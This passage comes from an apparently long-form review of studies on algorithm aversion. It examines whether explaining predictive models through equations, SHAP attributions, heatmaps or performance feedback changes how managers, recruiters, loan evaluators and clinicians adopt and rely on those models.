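The 754 managers were American participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, who spent about nine minutes in the role. Other participants, the workers, had solved puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then done a "job" that combined the two tasks. Each manager first saw the gender of 20 workers and their results on all three tasks, then made 20 hiring decisions, each between two workers with similar scores on the puzzles and the counting. Managers earned £2 if, in one decision drawn at random, they had picked the worker who did better at the job.

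At the end, the managers could keep their own decisions or hand them all to an algorithm. The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and the managers 56% of the time, so delegating was worth about 22 pence to the average manager. The researchers told the managers only that the algorithm had learned from the data of at least 200 workers to predict who would do better, not how accurate it was.

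In the basic version, 34.1% of managers delegated. For another group, Dargnies and colleagues disclosed the whole equation and put it into words:

$$\text{job score}=0.33\times\text{puzzles}+0.39\times\text{counting}-0.35\times\text{male}+2.6$$

The equation predicts a job score of 6.26 for a woman who solved four puzzles and six counting exercises, and 5.91 for a man with the same results. The woman's score is higher because women in the data had done better at the job than men with the same test results. A manager could use the equation to work out exactly what the algorithm would do with any pair of workers.

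In a third group, the researchers told each manager how many of their own 20 hires had been correct and whether they had overestimated or underestimated that number. This group learned nothing about the equation.

| What managers learned before choosing | Delegated to the algorithm | Made the choice that paid better for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| The algorithm's equation | 32.2% | 36.3% |
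| Their own results | 49.8% | 52.6% |

The equation had no significant effect. Given the sample size, the true effect could range from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about six, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The equation also had no significant effect on the workers' choice of whether a manager or the algorithm would decide about them.

Showing managers the equation is, in a way, a harder test of the idea behind attributions than showing them an attribution. The algorithm was opaque only because the researchers kept it secret, so disclosing the equation removed the opacity completely, which no attribution can do for a random forest. If opacity was what kept managers from delegating, the equation should have made them more willing to delegate, at least if they could read it.

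Dargnies and colleagues suggest that some people couldn't understand the equation and that a graphical presentation might work better, so bar charts might still help. They also suggest that the algorithm may have seemed too simple to be any good, which fits the results on forecasting. Or managers may have disliked what they saw in the equation, which takes 0.35 points off every man's score. Workers did care about the use of gender, since 59% of them chose an algorithm that ignored it, compared with 47% for the one that used it. Openness about a model may reassure some people and put others off, and the two effects can cancel out in the average.

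### Why feedback worked better

Learning about their own results gave the managers no information about the algorithm, but it made them more likely to delegate. It also improved their choices, while the equation barely improved them.

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. Managers who overrated their own hiring were less likely to delegate, and correcting their beliefs removed this reluctance. Overconfidence is surely part of the explanation, but the average manager was not very overconfident. Managers believed they had made 11.5 correct hires out of 20, and they had made 11.2. Only the men overestimated themselves on average (11.7 against 11.0). In the paper's regression, feedback raised delegation by roughly 13 points even for managers who had guessed their score exactly, and by about three more points for each hire by which they had guessed too high. So most of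 the effect would remain if managers were not overconfident on average. Perhaps managers find it easier to ignore a vague suspicion that they are only slightly better than a coin toss than to ignore a message confirming it.

Feedback of this kind is a serious alternative to explanation for encouraging adoption, but it requires someone who can score the decisions. In the experiment, the researchers knew the right answer for every pair because every worker had already done the job, but an employer doesn't have that information when hiring. Dargnies and colleagues concede that their setting was simpler than real hiring and that their managers were inexperienced. Feedback should be more practical for sales forecasts, where a company learns the true figure at the end of the month and can compare the manager's record with the model's.

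### Labels that raised adoption

Not every result on choice is negative. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), 449 American crowd workers ran an imaginary lemonade stand for fourteen days. Each day they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an advisor recommended a number, which they could accept or ignore. They earned coins worth two US cents each.

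All players received advice of the same quality, and the researchers varied only the sentence that introduced it.

| Label | What the player read about the advice |
|---|---|
| Human expert | A human advisor recommends the number |
| No explanation | An algorithm recommends the number |
| Global | The algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands |
| Feature-based | It also uses the player's own past sales and market demand |
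| Performance-based | It uses the lemonade-stand data and is 90% certain |

The "feature-based" label is the closest to an attribution, but still very different from one. It names two extra sources of data and gives no numbers, so a player could not tell whether market demand had raised or lowered the day's recommendation.

Ben David and colleagues counted the share of players who took the advice each day. They call this adoption, although it is closer to what researchers usually call reliance. On the first day of advice, 73% of players with the performance label took it, while the other labels averaged 57%. Stating the accuracy made a difference at this stage but naming the data did not, as one might expect from the preferences that Nussberger and colleagues found. The advice was then perfect for several days, and the share who took it rose to 85.5% overall. Once players could see that the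 advisor was good, no label did better than no explanation.

On the seventh day, the advisor told everyone to make ten cups, the maximum, and demand turned out to be zero. The next day, the share of players who took the advice fell to 61%. Among those with an unexplained algorithm, it fell by 41%, to 54%. It fell by 16% under the feature-based label and by 21% under the performance label. This is the most encouraging result for explanations among these experiments, because Dietvorst and his co-authors found that seeing an algorithm make a mistake puts people off algorithms.

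I would not put much weight on this result, however. Both differences only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper makes many comparisons across labels and days. Advice-taking also had more room to drop among the players without an explanation, since about nine in ten of them had been taking the advice before the mistake. It makes sense that the performance label would reduce the effect of a mistake, because a stated certainty of 90% implies that the advice will sometimes be wrong. I see no equally obvious reason why "market demand" would do the same.

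On the last day, Ben David and colleagues told players that the advice would no longer be free and asked what they would pay to keep it. Players with the unexplained algorithm offered 1.005 coins on average (about 2 cents), and those with any of the three explanations offered 1.774 (about 3.5 cents). The vaguest explanation, which mentioned only several years of data, did as well as the others.

These results are hard to use as evidence for attributions because there was no real model to explain. On the days of perfect advice, the researchers set the recommendation equal to the demand that was about to occur. The sentence about past sales and market demand was therefore in effect a placebo explanation, since it described nothing that had produced the number. The performance label, however, was true, because the advisor's record did match 90%.

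Offering players an autopilot had a larger effect than any of the labels, although it explained nothing about the advice. On day 11 they could switch it on to make the advised number of cups without being asked. The share who followed the advice, by hand or automatically, rose from 66% to 94%. A manager who has to answer for the result might be less willing to give up the decision than someone playing a game for a few dollars.

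### An "explanation" that lists benefits

A study of investment decisions found a large effect in hiring. Tom Gubini and Svenja Marsula describe it in *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*, in FM magazine. AICPA & CIMA, the professional body that publishes the magazine, has also published a report, *Algorithm Aversion in Internal Investment Decision-Making* (2025). Participants played a manager choosing one of three machines or one of three job candidates, on five comparable criteria such as annual cost. They could buy advice from an algorithm for a small price, meant to deter people who were only curious.

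Without an explanation, about 50% requested advice on the machine and about 20% on the candidate. With an explanation, requests for advice on the candidate rose to nearly the same level as those on the machine, which hardly changed. The report's summary recommends explanations especially for tasks like hiring.

However, the explanation consisted of five reasons why management considered it advantageous to request the advice. Such an endorsement may be a good way to introduce software, but it does not explain how the algorithm weighs a candidate. Gubini and Marsula also tested a more technical explanation, which worked better than no explanation but less well than the list of benefits. The article does not report the number of participants or how certain the differences are, so it is hard to judge how seriously to take the result for the technical version.

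In the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, showing people a hiring algorithm's equation did not increase adoption, whereas in this study, telling them that management approved of an algorithm roughly doubled adoption or more. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Requesting advice, for example, is a smaller step than giving up the decision, and FM magazine reports that almost 80% of those who requested the advice took some account of it, so about a fifth paid for it and then ignored it. Still, anyone who reads that "explanations" increase the use of algorithms in hiring should check which kind of explanation is meant.

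### Do trust and choice move together?

Stated trust and use seem only loosely related in the few experiments that measured both. After the lemonade game, Ben David and colleagues asked the players seven questions about trust. Players with above-average scores had been more likely to take the advice on days 8 and 10, shortly after it failed. They had not been significantly more likely to take it on day 3, when it was new, or on day 7, after a run of perfect advice, and they did not offer to pay more for it. Trust may matter mainly when people have a reason for doubt. But players who had stuck with the advisor may have reported trust partly because it matched what they had already done.

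Even two measures of choice can give different results. Explanations raised the price that players offered for the advice but did not significantly raise the share who wanted to keep it. Once the advice cost something, 79% of the players with the unexplained algorithm still wanted it, compared with 63% of those with the human expert. Yet the players with the human expert offered, if anything, slightly more. A vendor's evidence that clients would pay more for a model with explanations therefore doesn't show that more of them would use it.

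The students in the spare-parts task showed the clearest mismatch between what people said and what they did, though they said they wanted explanations, which isn't quite the same as saying they would trust an explained algorithm. Words and actions also differed in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where attributions slightly changed what people did but not their trust scores. So a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of adoption.

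Hamm and colleagues tested real attributions but gave people no choice about whether to have the system, while the experiments on delegation and payment gave people a choice but showed them no attributions. Röder and Seiter (2024), in *The Impact of Explanatory Strategies on Employee Trust in Algorithmic Forecasts*, registered a trial that would come closer to combining attributions with a choice. They planned to have about 540 crowd workers play store managers who set a sales target with the help of an AI forecast. Some would see the forecast alone, some would also see how important each feature was, and others would see a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to differ for the forecast to change.

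The managers could then ask their supervisor for advice, at a cost to their bonus. Röder and Seiter wanted to know whether managers seek this reassurance before acting on an algorithm's forecast, and whether an explanation changes this. They registered hypotheses in both directions, because an explanation might give managers enough confidence to do without the supervisor or draw their attention to something in the forecast that worries them. How much weight managers gave the AI's forecast was a secondary outcome. The registry entry dates from August 2024. The researchers last updated it on 11 March 2025, the day the trial was due to start, and it lists no results.

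## What happened when organisations explained predictions to their staff?

Employees often form a view of a case before they see the model's prediction. This can help them catch the model's mistakes, but it also gives them a reason to reject good predictions. The few field studies of explained predictions include examples of both.

### Two models for stocking shops

The fashion company Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators to decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how the allocators used two forecasting models. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of the decisions came with advice based on a weighted average of the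 previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with advice based on a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays.

An allocator can check a weighted average in their head, but nobody could work through the machine-learning model's calculations that way. Suppose the average gives last week a weight of 0.5 and the two weeks before that 0.3 and 0.2. A shop that sold 20 handbags last week and 10 in each of the earlier weeks gets a forecast of $0.5\times20+0.3\times10+0.2\times10=15$. The allocator can also dispute the forecast, perhaps because last week included a public holiday.

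The allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often when they saw demand as highly uncertain, and they made better decisions with that model. When they overruled the simple model, shops ran out of stock more often and earned less.

To find out why, DeStefano and her co-authors conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. The interviews suggested two reasons. The first is what the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a recommendation in the mistaken belief that one understands the process behind it. When the simple model produced a surprising number, allocators made up a story about how the inputs had led to it, found fault with the story and overruled the model. The second is "social proofing", which means involving respected colleagues in developing and testing an algorithm. The allocators knew that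 their peers had helped to build the opaque model and took this as a sign that its advice was sound.

This challenges the expectation that understanding produces acceptance, but it doesn't show what an attribution would do, because the experiment compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation. An allocator who overrules a three-week average because it ignores an upcoming promotion may understand the model well. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as similar in performance, which weakens this objection, but models with the same average error can still make different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to anticipate.

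A further problem is that only the opaque model had colleagues' involvement. The researchers attribute the difference in acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators couldn't interrogate. Peers also mattered in a field study described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when other drivers were doing something else, or when the advice conflicted with their own experience of a place.

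A fairer test would show every allocator the machine-learning model, tell them all the same thing about who built it, and add a SHAP chart for half of them. A laboratory experiment comes closer to this than the Tapestry experiment does. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers order loaves for an imaginary bread shop with advice from a single algorithm. Workers who received only general information about the AI followed its advice in 45.2% of rounds. Those who received the fullest explanation, covering both the AI's purpose and its calculations, followed it in 35.7%. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the advice.

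Explaining only the purpose did not reduce use. Use seems to have dropped because people saw the steps of the calculation, which Altintas and colleagues think made them believe they could work out a better order themselves. An attribution does not show those steps, but it gives an allocator something specific to dispute, such as a bar attributing eight of the forecast's units to a promotion. Attributions could therefore plausibly lead to overconfident troubleshooting too.

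### Job counsellors and their prior beliefs

For *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) worked with a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. Whenever someone registered as unemployed, a counsellor ran a model that used 95 features to classify the person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. All counsellors used the same model, but only some saw feature attributions.

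Counsellors in three centres saw only the model's assessment, while those in three others also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important. For a high-risk case, these were the six that raised the predicted risk most. For a medium-risk case, they were three that raised it and three that lowered it. Counsellors then kept or replaced the assessment and rated their confidence in the final version from 1 to 5.

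Wan and his co-authors expected the counsellors to become more confident when the list matched what they already believed. For example, a counsellor might think that people over 56 struggle to find work, and see "over 56" on the list for a high-risk client. The list describes only the model, but the counsellor is likely to read "high risk, because over 56" as a claim about the labour market, which would seem to confirm their own theory. They would not gain this confidence about a client with the same risk if they thought the listed features were irrelevant.

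Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. It could affect hiring in the same way. Wan and his co-authors imagine two candidates with equally good predictions, one attributed to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. A manager who values PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and hire them.

The researchers could not ask the counsellors what they believed about every client, so they inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' decisions. They used a statistical model to find the seven features that best predicted the final assessments, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. For each client, they then counted how many of these seven were among SHAP's top six. They measured how much more confident counsellors were about clients with a large overlap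 than about clients with a small one, and compared this difference between centres that displayed SHAP's list and centres that did not.

| Clients with at least four shared features, compared with clients who had | Extra confidence in centres that displayed SHAP (on a scale from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.284 |
| One at most | 0.078 |
| Two at most | 0.028 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but only the first is big enough to matter much. It compares clients whose lists largely matched the counsellors' apparent beliefs with clients whose lists had nothing in common with those beliefs.

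The lists seem to have raised counsellors' confidence for some clients and lowered it for others. Where the regressions show a clear effect of SHAP for clients with little overlap, the effect is negative, apparently because unfamiliar lists unsettled counsellors. The lists could also make counsellors more confident in rejecting the model. When counsellors raised a client's risk above the model's assessment, they were more confident in doing so if the list contained features that typically led them to raise it. Their confidence was 0.265 points higher for clients with at least two such features than for clients with none.

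*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that explanations slightly increased confidence overall but had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The explanations were therefore of little benefit to the agency.

The evidence for confirmation bias is suggestive at best, mainly because there were only six centres. Wan and colleagues assigned whole centres to SHAP but calculated statistical significance by shuffling individual assessments, as if they had assigned each client separately. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the actual choice produced the largest effect, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in 20. The researchers reply that differences between centres are unlikely to explain why the effect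 grows with the overlap. But the effect would also grow with the overlap if counsellors in the three SHAP centres were already surer of their judgement about, say, older clients.

The measure of beliefs is also imperfect, because counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's, and those at half the centres had also seen the SHAP list. Some of the seven "beliefs" may therefore have come from the model.

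### Loan evaluators who disagreed selectively

Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They started from the observation that a lender gains nothing from an evaluator who always agrees with the model, since the model alone would give the same decisions. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four conditions.

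So the evaluators were useful even without a rationale. Seeing one led them to overrule the algorithm in different cases. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that disclosing the rationale did not substantially increase disagreement but made overrides "more selective and more effective".

In a hypothetical set of 100 applications, an algorithm judges 90 correctly and an evaluator overrules it ten times. If five of these overrides correct a mistake and five create one, 90 decisions are still correct. If eight correct a mistake and two create one, 96 are correct. The evaluator follows the algorithm 90 times in both cases, so a vendor who measures success by the agreement rate would see no difference.

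The evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because of what Lu calls "self-contradiction", where the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but list factors that mostly favour them. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in such cases, and more likely to be right, but disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The useful overrides mostly approved applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly rejected, without significantly increasing the number of risky approvals.

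This is a good reason to show staff a rationale, but it isn't evidence that a rationale makes them more willing to follow a model. The rationale helped because it gave evaluators a reason to reject particular predictions. It sounds similar to a feature attribution because it highlighted factors in the case, although a list of factors doesn't necessarily assign a number to each one.

Another field experiment, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), varied the amount of information and the presence of machine explanations at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved on the machine only when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation. With both, human involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with machine-only decisions, and gender gaps also shrank. Evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections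 exposed the machine's mistakes.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether evaluators add anything without a rationale, perhaps because conditions at the lenders differed. Both show that explanations and other information can work together. Data from a small-business lender in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this, although the study did not test explanations. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to record as numbers. They added less when they were averse to algorithms or mentally tired. An officer who knows something about a borrower that isn't in the model's inputs has more to compare with the model's reasons than one who has only those inputs.

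### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

The best result for attributions comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with factory workers at Siemens and radiologists in the United States. A heatmap is an attribution laid over an image. It colours the parts that matter most to the prediction or, in the factory version, the places the AI flagged as possible defects.

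At Siemens, every available worker on one shift took part. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of electronic products, a task copied from their actual job. All the workers saw a reference picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score for each picture, from 0 to 100. The only difference was that one randomly chosen group also saw the heatmaps. The 113 radiologists also had 35 minutes to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the AI's score alone or the score and a heatmap.

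Both groups saw identical scores, so the experiments isolate the effect of the heatmap. The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy. In the factory, this is the average of the share of defective products that workers rejected and the share of faultless ones they approved, so someone who approved everything would get 50%, however rare defects were.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
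|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Gap between the two | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what appropriate reliance requires. They did worse without heatmaps than the AI would have done alone, but 73.1% of the workers did better than the AI when they had them. They took no longer with heatmaps, at about five seconds per picture.

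The radiologists' results were more mixed. With heatmaps, they too became more accurate, but they followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong predictions barely grew. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the gain came from raising fewer false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary tests. But they overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without, which matters to a hospital that employs radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes.

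A likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the AI's prediction by looking. If the heatmap marked a corner of a circuit board, the worker could compare that corner with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing or the AI had reacted to a speck of dust. The worker did not have to search the whole board. A radiologist has no earlier, healthy picture of the same patient's lungs to compare against, and still has to judge whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues gave the reference picture to both groups of workers, so they did not test how much it contributed.

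A recruiter's bar chart is harder to check than either. The recruiter can confirm that a candidate has five years of experience, but cannot tell whether five years deserve 17.5 points. The recruiter also has no reference picture of a good employee. The factory result is therefore strong evidence that attributions can help staff use a model well, but a weak guide to hiring or credit.

The factory study also appears to have had only 48 participants, judging by its 9,600 assessments, and each used the heatmaps for a single session. Workers saw the AI's score whether or not they wanted it, so the study measured reliance and performance, not willingness to adopt.

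### Staff who said that SHAP raised their trust

The findings closest to what vendors hope for come from a survey at a car manufacturer. The company sometimes pays part of a customer's repair bill as goodwill, and an opaque model suggests how much of the labour and parts it should pay for. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) developed explanations for the staff who assess these claims. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers, though the paper states that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

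The explanations used SHAP, but the staff preferred a written version to charts. The text ranked the features of a claim without showing how much each one counted. In a web survey, 23 people compared the designs and rated the system. Eleven used the model, six had built it, and six scrutinised it, such as managers and auditors. The median answer was "agree" to the statements that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the suggested contribution because of it, and that it would help them finish faster.

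These are encouraging answers from people who know the job, but they are self-reports. Nobody used the system without explanations for comparison, and Haas and colleagues did not record whether the assessors followed its suggestions. Asking people whether an explanation increased their trust also suggests the desired answer. The staff had also helped to shape the explanations, and the researchers think this involvement improved attitudes towards the system. This is similar to social proofing at Tapestry, where involving colleagues appeared to help a model that had no explanation.

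The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says all groups agreed that the explanations "significantly increase" their trust. The statistical test behind this claim compared the answers of users, builders and scrutineers, and found no significant difference. It did not test whether trust increased, and with groups of 11, six and six, it would detect only large differences between them. The researchers do warn that more trust could lead to over-reliance, and they suggest monitoring decisions for signs of it.

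### Clearance prices at Zara

At the clothing chain Zara, managers began to follow a pricing model more closely after the company changed what it told them about their own results. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended clearance prices, and revenue from clearance sales rose by 5.8%. Zara left the final decision to its country managers, but expected them to follow the recommendations because the pilot had gone well and their bonuses grew with revenue.

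Managers at Zara often did not follow the software's pricing recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that during the winter 2010 campaign, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchise companies ran them. Managers commonly deviated by cutting a price that the software recommended keeping. IESE Insight, in *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, adds that revenue was lower for managers who deviated more often.

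The managers had always set prices to clear the stock, and their weekly reports showed how soon each product would sell out. The software maximised revenue, which can mean keeping a price high and leaving some stock unsold. Managers were more likely to overrule it when a product would take longer to sell out. A feature attribution might have shown them that the forecast depended on last week's sales, but it would not have changed their view that prices should clear the stock.

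Zara changed the display twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue measure, the campaign's takings as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. A manager with stock worth €1 million at full price and takings of €450,000 would see a score of 45. The measure had no detectable effect. In summer 2012 the company added the same manager's score from the same week a year earlier. A manager could then see, for example, that 45 was five points lower than last year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points.

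The second change, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call "interpretability", made a revenue figure easier to interpret, but not the model. It is more like the feedback on hiring results that led people to delegate more in the laboratory than like a SHAP chart.

Zara introduced each change for everyone at once, so the study is not a randomised experiment. The researchers compared franchises with the countries where Zara owned the shops. Managers in those countries had helped to develop the display. Anything else that affected only franchises in 2012 could distort the estimate. The managers who had followed the software least improved most, by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most dropped by 4.7. Some of that convergence would have happened anyway, because unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average. That tendency is less likely to explain the overall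 rise.

### Do staff keep using the model?

Zara is also the only one of these organisations with evidence over several years. Its data cover seven campaigns, and the franchises were still following the software more closely in winter 2013 than in 2010. Zara's earlier experience suggests that short trials can mislead, because managers ignored the software once it reached the rest of the company, even though the pilot had succeeded.

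None of these studies provides a comparable record for attributions. The job centres used SHAP for nine months, but Wan and colleagues pooled the assessments and did not examine whether counsellors' reactions changed as they got used to the lists. A counsellor may find a list informative in the first week but click past it by the thirtieth. The Siemens workers had at most 35 minutes with their heatmaps, and the goodwill assessors answered a survey.

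Only the research in job centres and the two inspection experiments clearly compared the same model with and without an attribution. In all of them, the organisation or the researchers decided that staff would see the model. No field study has tested whether attributions lead managers to adopt a model and keep using it.

Low use of a model is not always a failure. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* also describes a large field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, where letting people adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that algorithmic assignment accounted for only a small fraction of the job seekers they studied in Flanders. The counsellors appeared to have valuable information about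 the people they advised that a risk score would have missed.

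## How do recruiters and HR managers respond to explained recommendations?

None of these organisations used explained predictions to decide whom to hire. The evidence on hiring comes mostly from experiments with invented applicants, and many of the participants were students playing the role of recruiter. The experiments with real HR staff either showed them no explanations or asked what they thought of the explanations without asking them to choose an applicant.

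### How recruiters treat advice without an explanation

In one experiment, recruiters followed an algorithm's bad advice more than their stated trust in it would suggest. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, gave 694 French professionals who screen applicants a job description and two CVs, one of which suited the job better. Some participants also saw a recommendation from a human expert, some saw one from an algorithm, and a control group saw neither. Some recommendations favoured the weaker CV.

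The recruiters said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. But when the advice was wrong, the algorithm influenced them more.

| Advice | Ranked the weaker CV first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from a human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from an algorithm | 55.4% |

When the algorithm was right, its advice barely changed how the recruiters scored the two CVs. More experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow its wrong advice, although that result is only borderline statistically significant.

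Each person made only one choice, between two short CVs, so the experiment can't show what recruiters do after months with the same software. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also hesitate to call the result blind obedience, since participants may have assumed that the algorithm had noticed something in the CV that they had missed. That is a reasonable assumption about an unexplained recommendation. An explanation ought to help, because a recruiter who could see that the algorithm had relied on nothing special would have less reason to defer to it.

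### Heatmaps and bar charts beside a CV

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues tested this idea as part of five preregistered experiments with 1,403 people, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024). Participants played a recruiter hiring a head of quality management for a car company. They compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. The researchers had written the CVs so that exactly half of the applicants met the criteria, and every decision therefore had a known right answer. Most participants also saw the results of a supposed prescreening, which were right 75% of the time. A control group saw only the CVs.

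The first two experiments tested whether the source of the advice mattered. Some participants read that it came from a new colleague, others that it came from a program called AI-Hire, and the label made little difference. Experiment 1a used 370 students, and Experiment 1b repeated it with 242 HR employees with an average of about three years' HR experience. Without advice, the students and the HR employees each judged 68.2% of the CVs correctly. With wrong advice, accuracy fell to 57.6% for the students and 55.9% for the HR employees.

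Because students and HR employees behaved so similarly, Cecil and colleagues used only students for the three experiments on explanations. Between a quarter and a half of them had some experience in HR, but none of the HR employees from Experiment 1b saw an explanation. Applying the results to recruiters therefore assumes that they would react to explanations as students do, which the two groups' similar scores on a task without explanations only weakly support.

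In Experiments 2a and 2b, the explanation was a heatmap on the CV that coloured the words AI-Hire supposedly found relevant, with darker shades for more important ones. The heatmap resembled the output of an attribution method such as LIME, but the researchers had staged both it and the advice. The shading showed how important a word was, but not whether it counted for or against the applicant.

Some participants had found the heatmaps overwhelming, so Experiment 2c used a simpler display. A bar for each criterion showed how far the applicant met it, from 0 to 100%. The bar was green at 100% and red otherwise. Its length described the applicant, not the criterion's contribution to the verdict, so the display was not an attribution. It should still have made some mistakes obvious, such as a verdict of "unsuitable" when every bar was green.

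| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Correct with no advice | Correct with AI advice alone | Correct with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 242 HR employees | None tested | 68.2% | 68.1% | – |
| 2a | 328 students, one minute per CV | Heatmap | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| 2b | 143 students, unlimited time | Heatmap | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| 2c | 320 students | Bar chart | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

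The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three experiments. In Experiment 2a, only the group with heatmaps did significantly better than the control group, but it scored just 0.7 points higher than the group that saw the same advice without a heatmap. No group's average reached 75%, the score it would have got by accepting every verdict.

The explanations did not help people reject wrong advice either. In these three experiments, participants with and without explanations together followed 37% to 39% of the wrong verdicts. They would have made many of these mistakes anyway, since the control groups misjudged 27% to 29% of the CVs with no advice. Wrong advice therefore added about ten mistakes per hundred CVs. People who had one minute per CV followed wrong advice slightly less often with a heatmap, and people with unlimited time followed it slightly more often,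 but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Cecil and colleagues do report one benefit. People with unlimited time followed correct advice more often when they saw heatmaps. The evidence is weak because only 95 people in that experiment received advice, and the test of whether heatmaps affected responses to correct and incorrect advice differently was not statistically significant.

The bar charts did raise participants' confidence in their decisions when the advice was wrong, but hardly changed it when the advice was right. Participants without charts rated their confidence 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so some of them seem to have sensed a problem. Among those with charts, the difference was only about 0.05 points.

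The researchers suggest a harmless explanation, that the charts may have made wrong advice easier to recognise, so people felt surer about overruling it. But people with charts did not overrule wrong advice significantly more often, so some of the added confidence may have come from people who followed it. The published averages can't show whether this happened, because they combine people who followed the wrong advice with people who rejected it. If the charts did make people more confident in wrong advice, they removed a useful doubt, since a recruiter who feels unsure can reread the CV or ask a colleague.

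The task was stricter than real recruiting, where an employer may forgive a missing qualification, and participants knew that a wrong decision would harm nobody. However, the strict criteria should have made the explanations more useful, because anyone could check a highlighted qualification against the list. The heatmaps still did not help participants as they had helped the factory workers at Siemens, who were doing a familiar task with a real model. Being able to check an explanation does not seem to be enough to make it useful.

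### HR managers rate an explained ranking

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck showed explanations to 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a commercial dashboard that ranks applicants. In the vendor's original, the applicant in first place had a much lower "skill match" than those below, and nothing on the screen explained why. Most of the dashboards that vendors advertised as AI did not explicitly indicate that a computer had generated the results.

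Every manager first assessed the plain ranking and then the same ranking with one of three additions, chosen at random. "Important features" listed what had mattered for each applicant, such as expected salary and work experience. "What if?" gave a counterfactual explanation, such as that an applicant would rank lower if they asked for a salary above €49,000. "Ranking criteria" described the model's general criteria for ranking applicants.

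The list of important features is the closest of the three to a feature attribution, but it included no numbers. A manager could see that salary had mattered for an applicant, but not how much it had mattered compared with experience.

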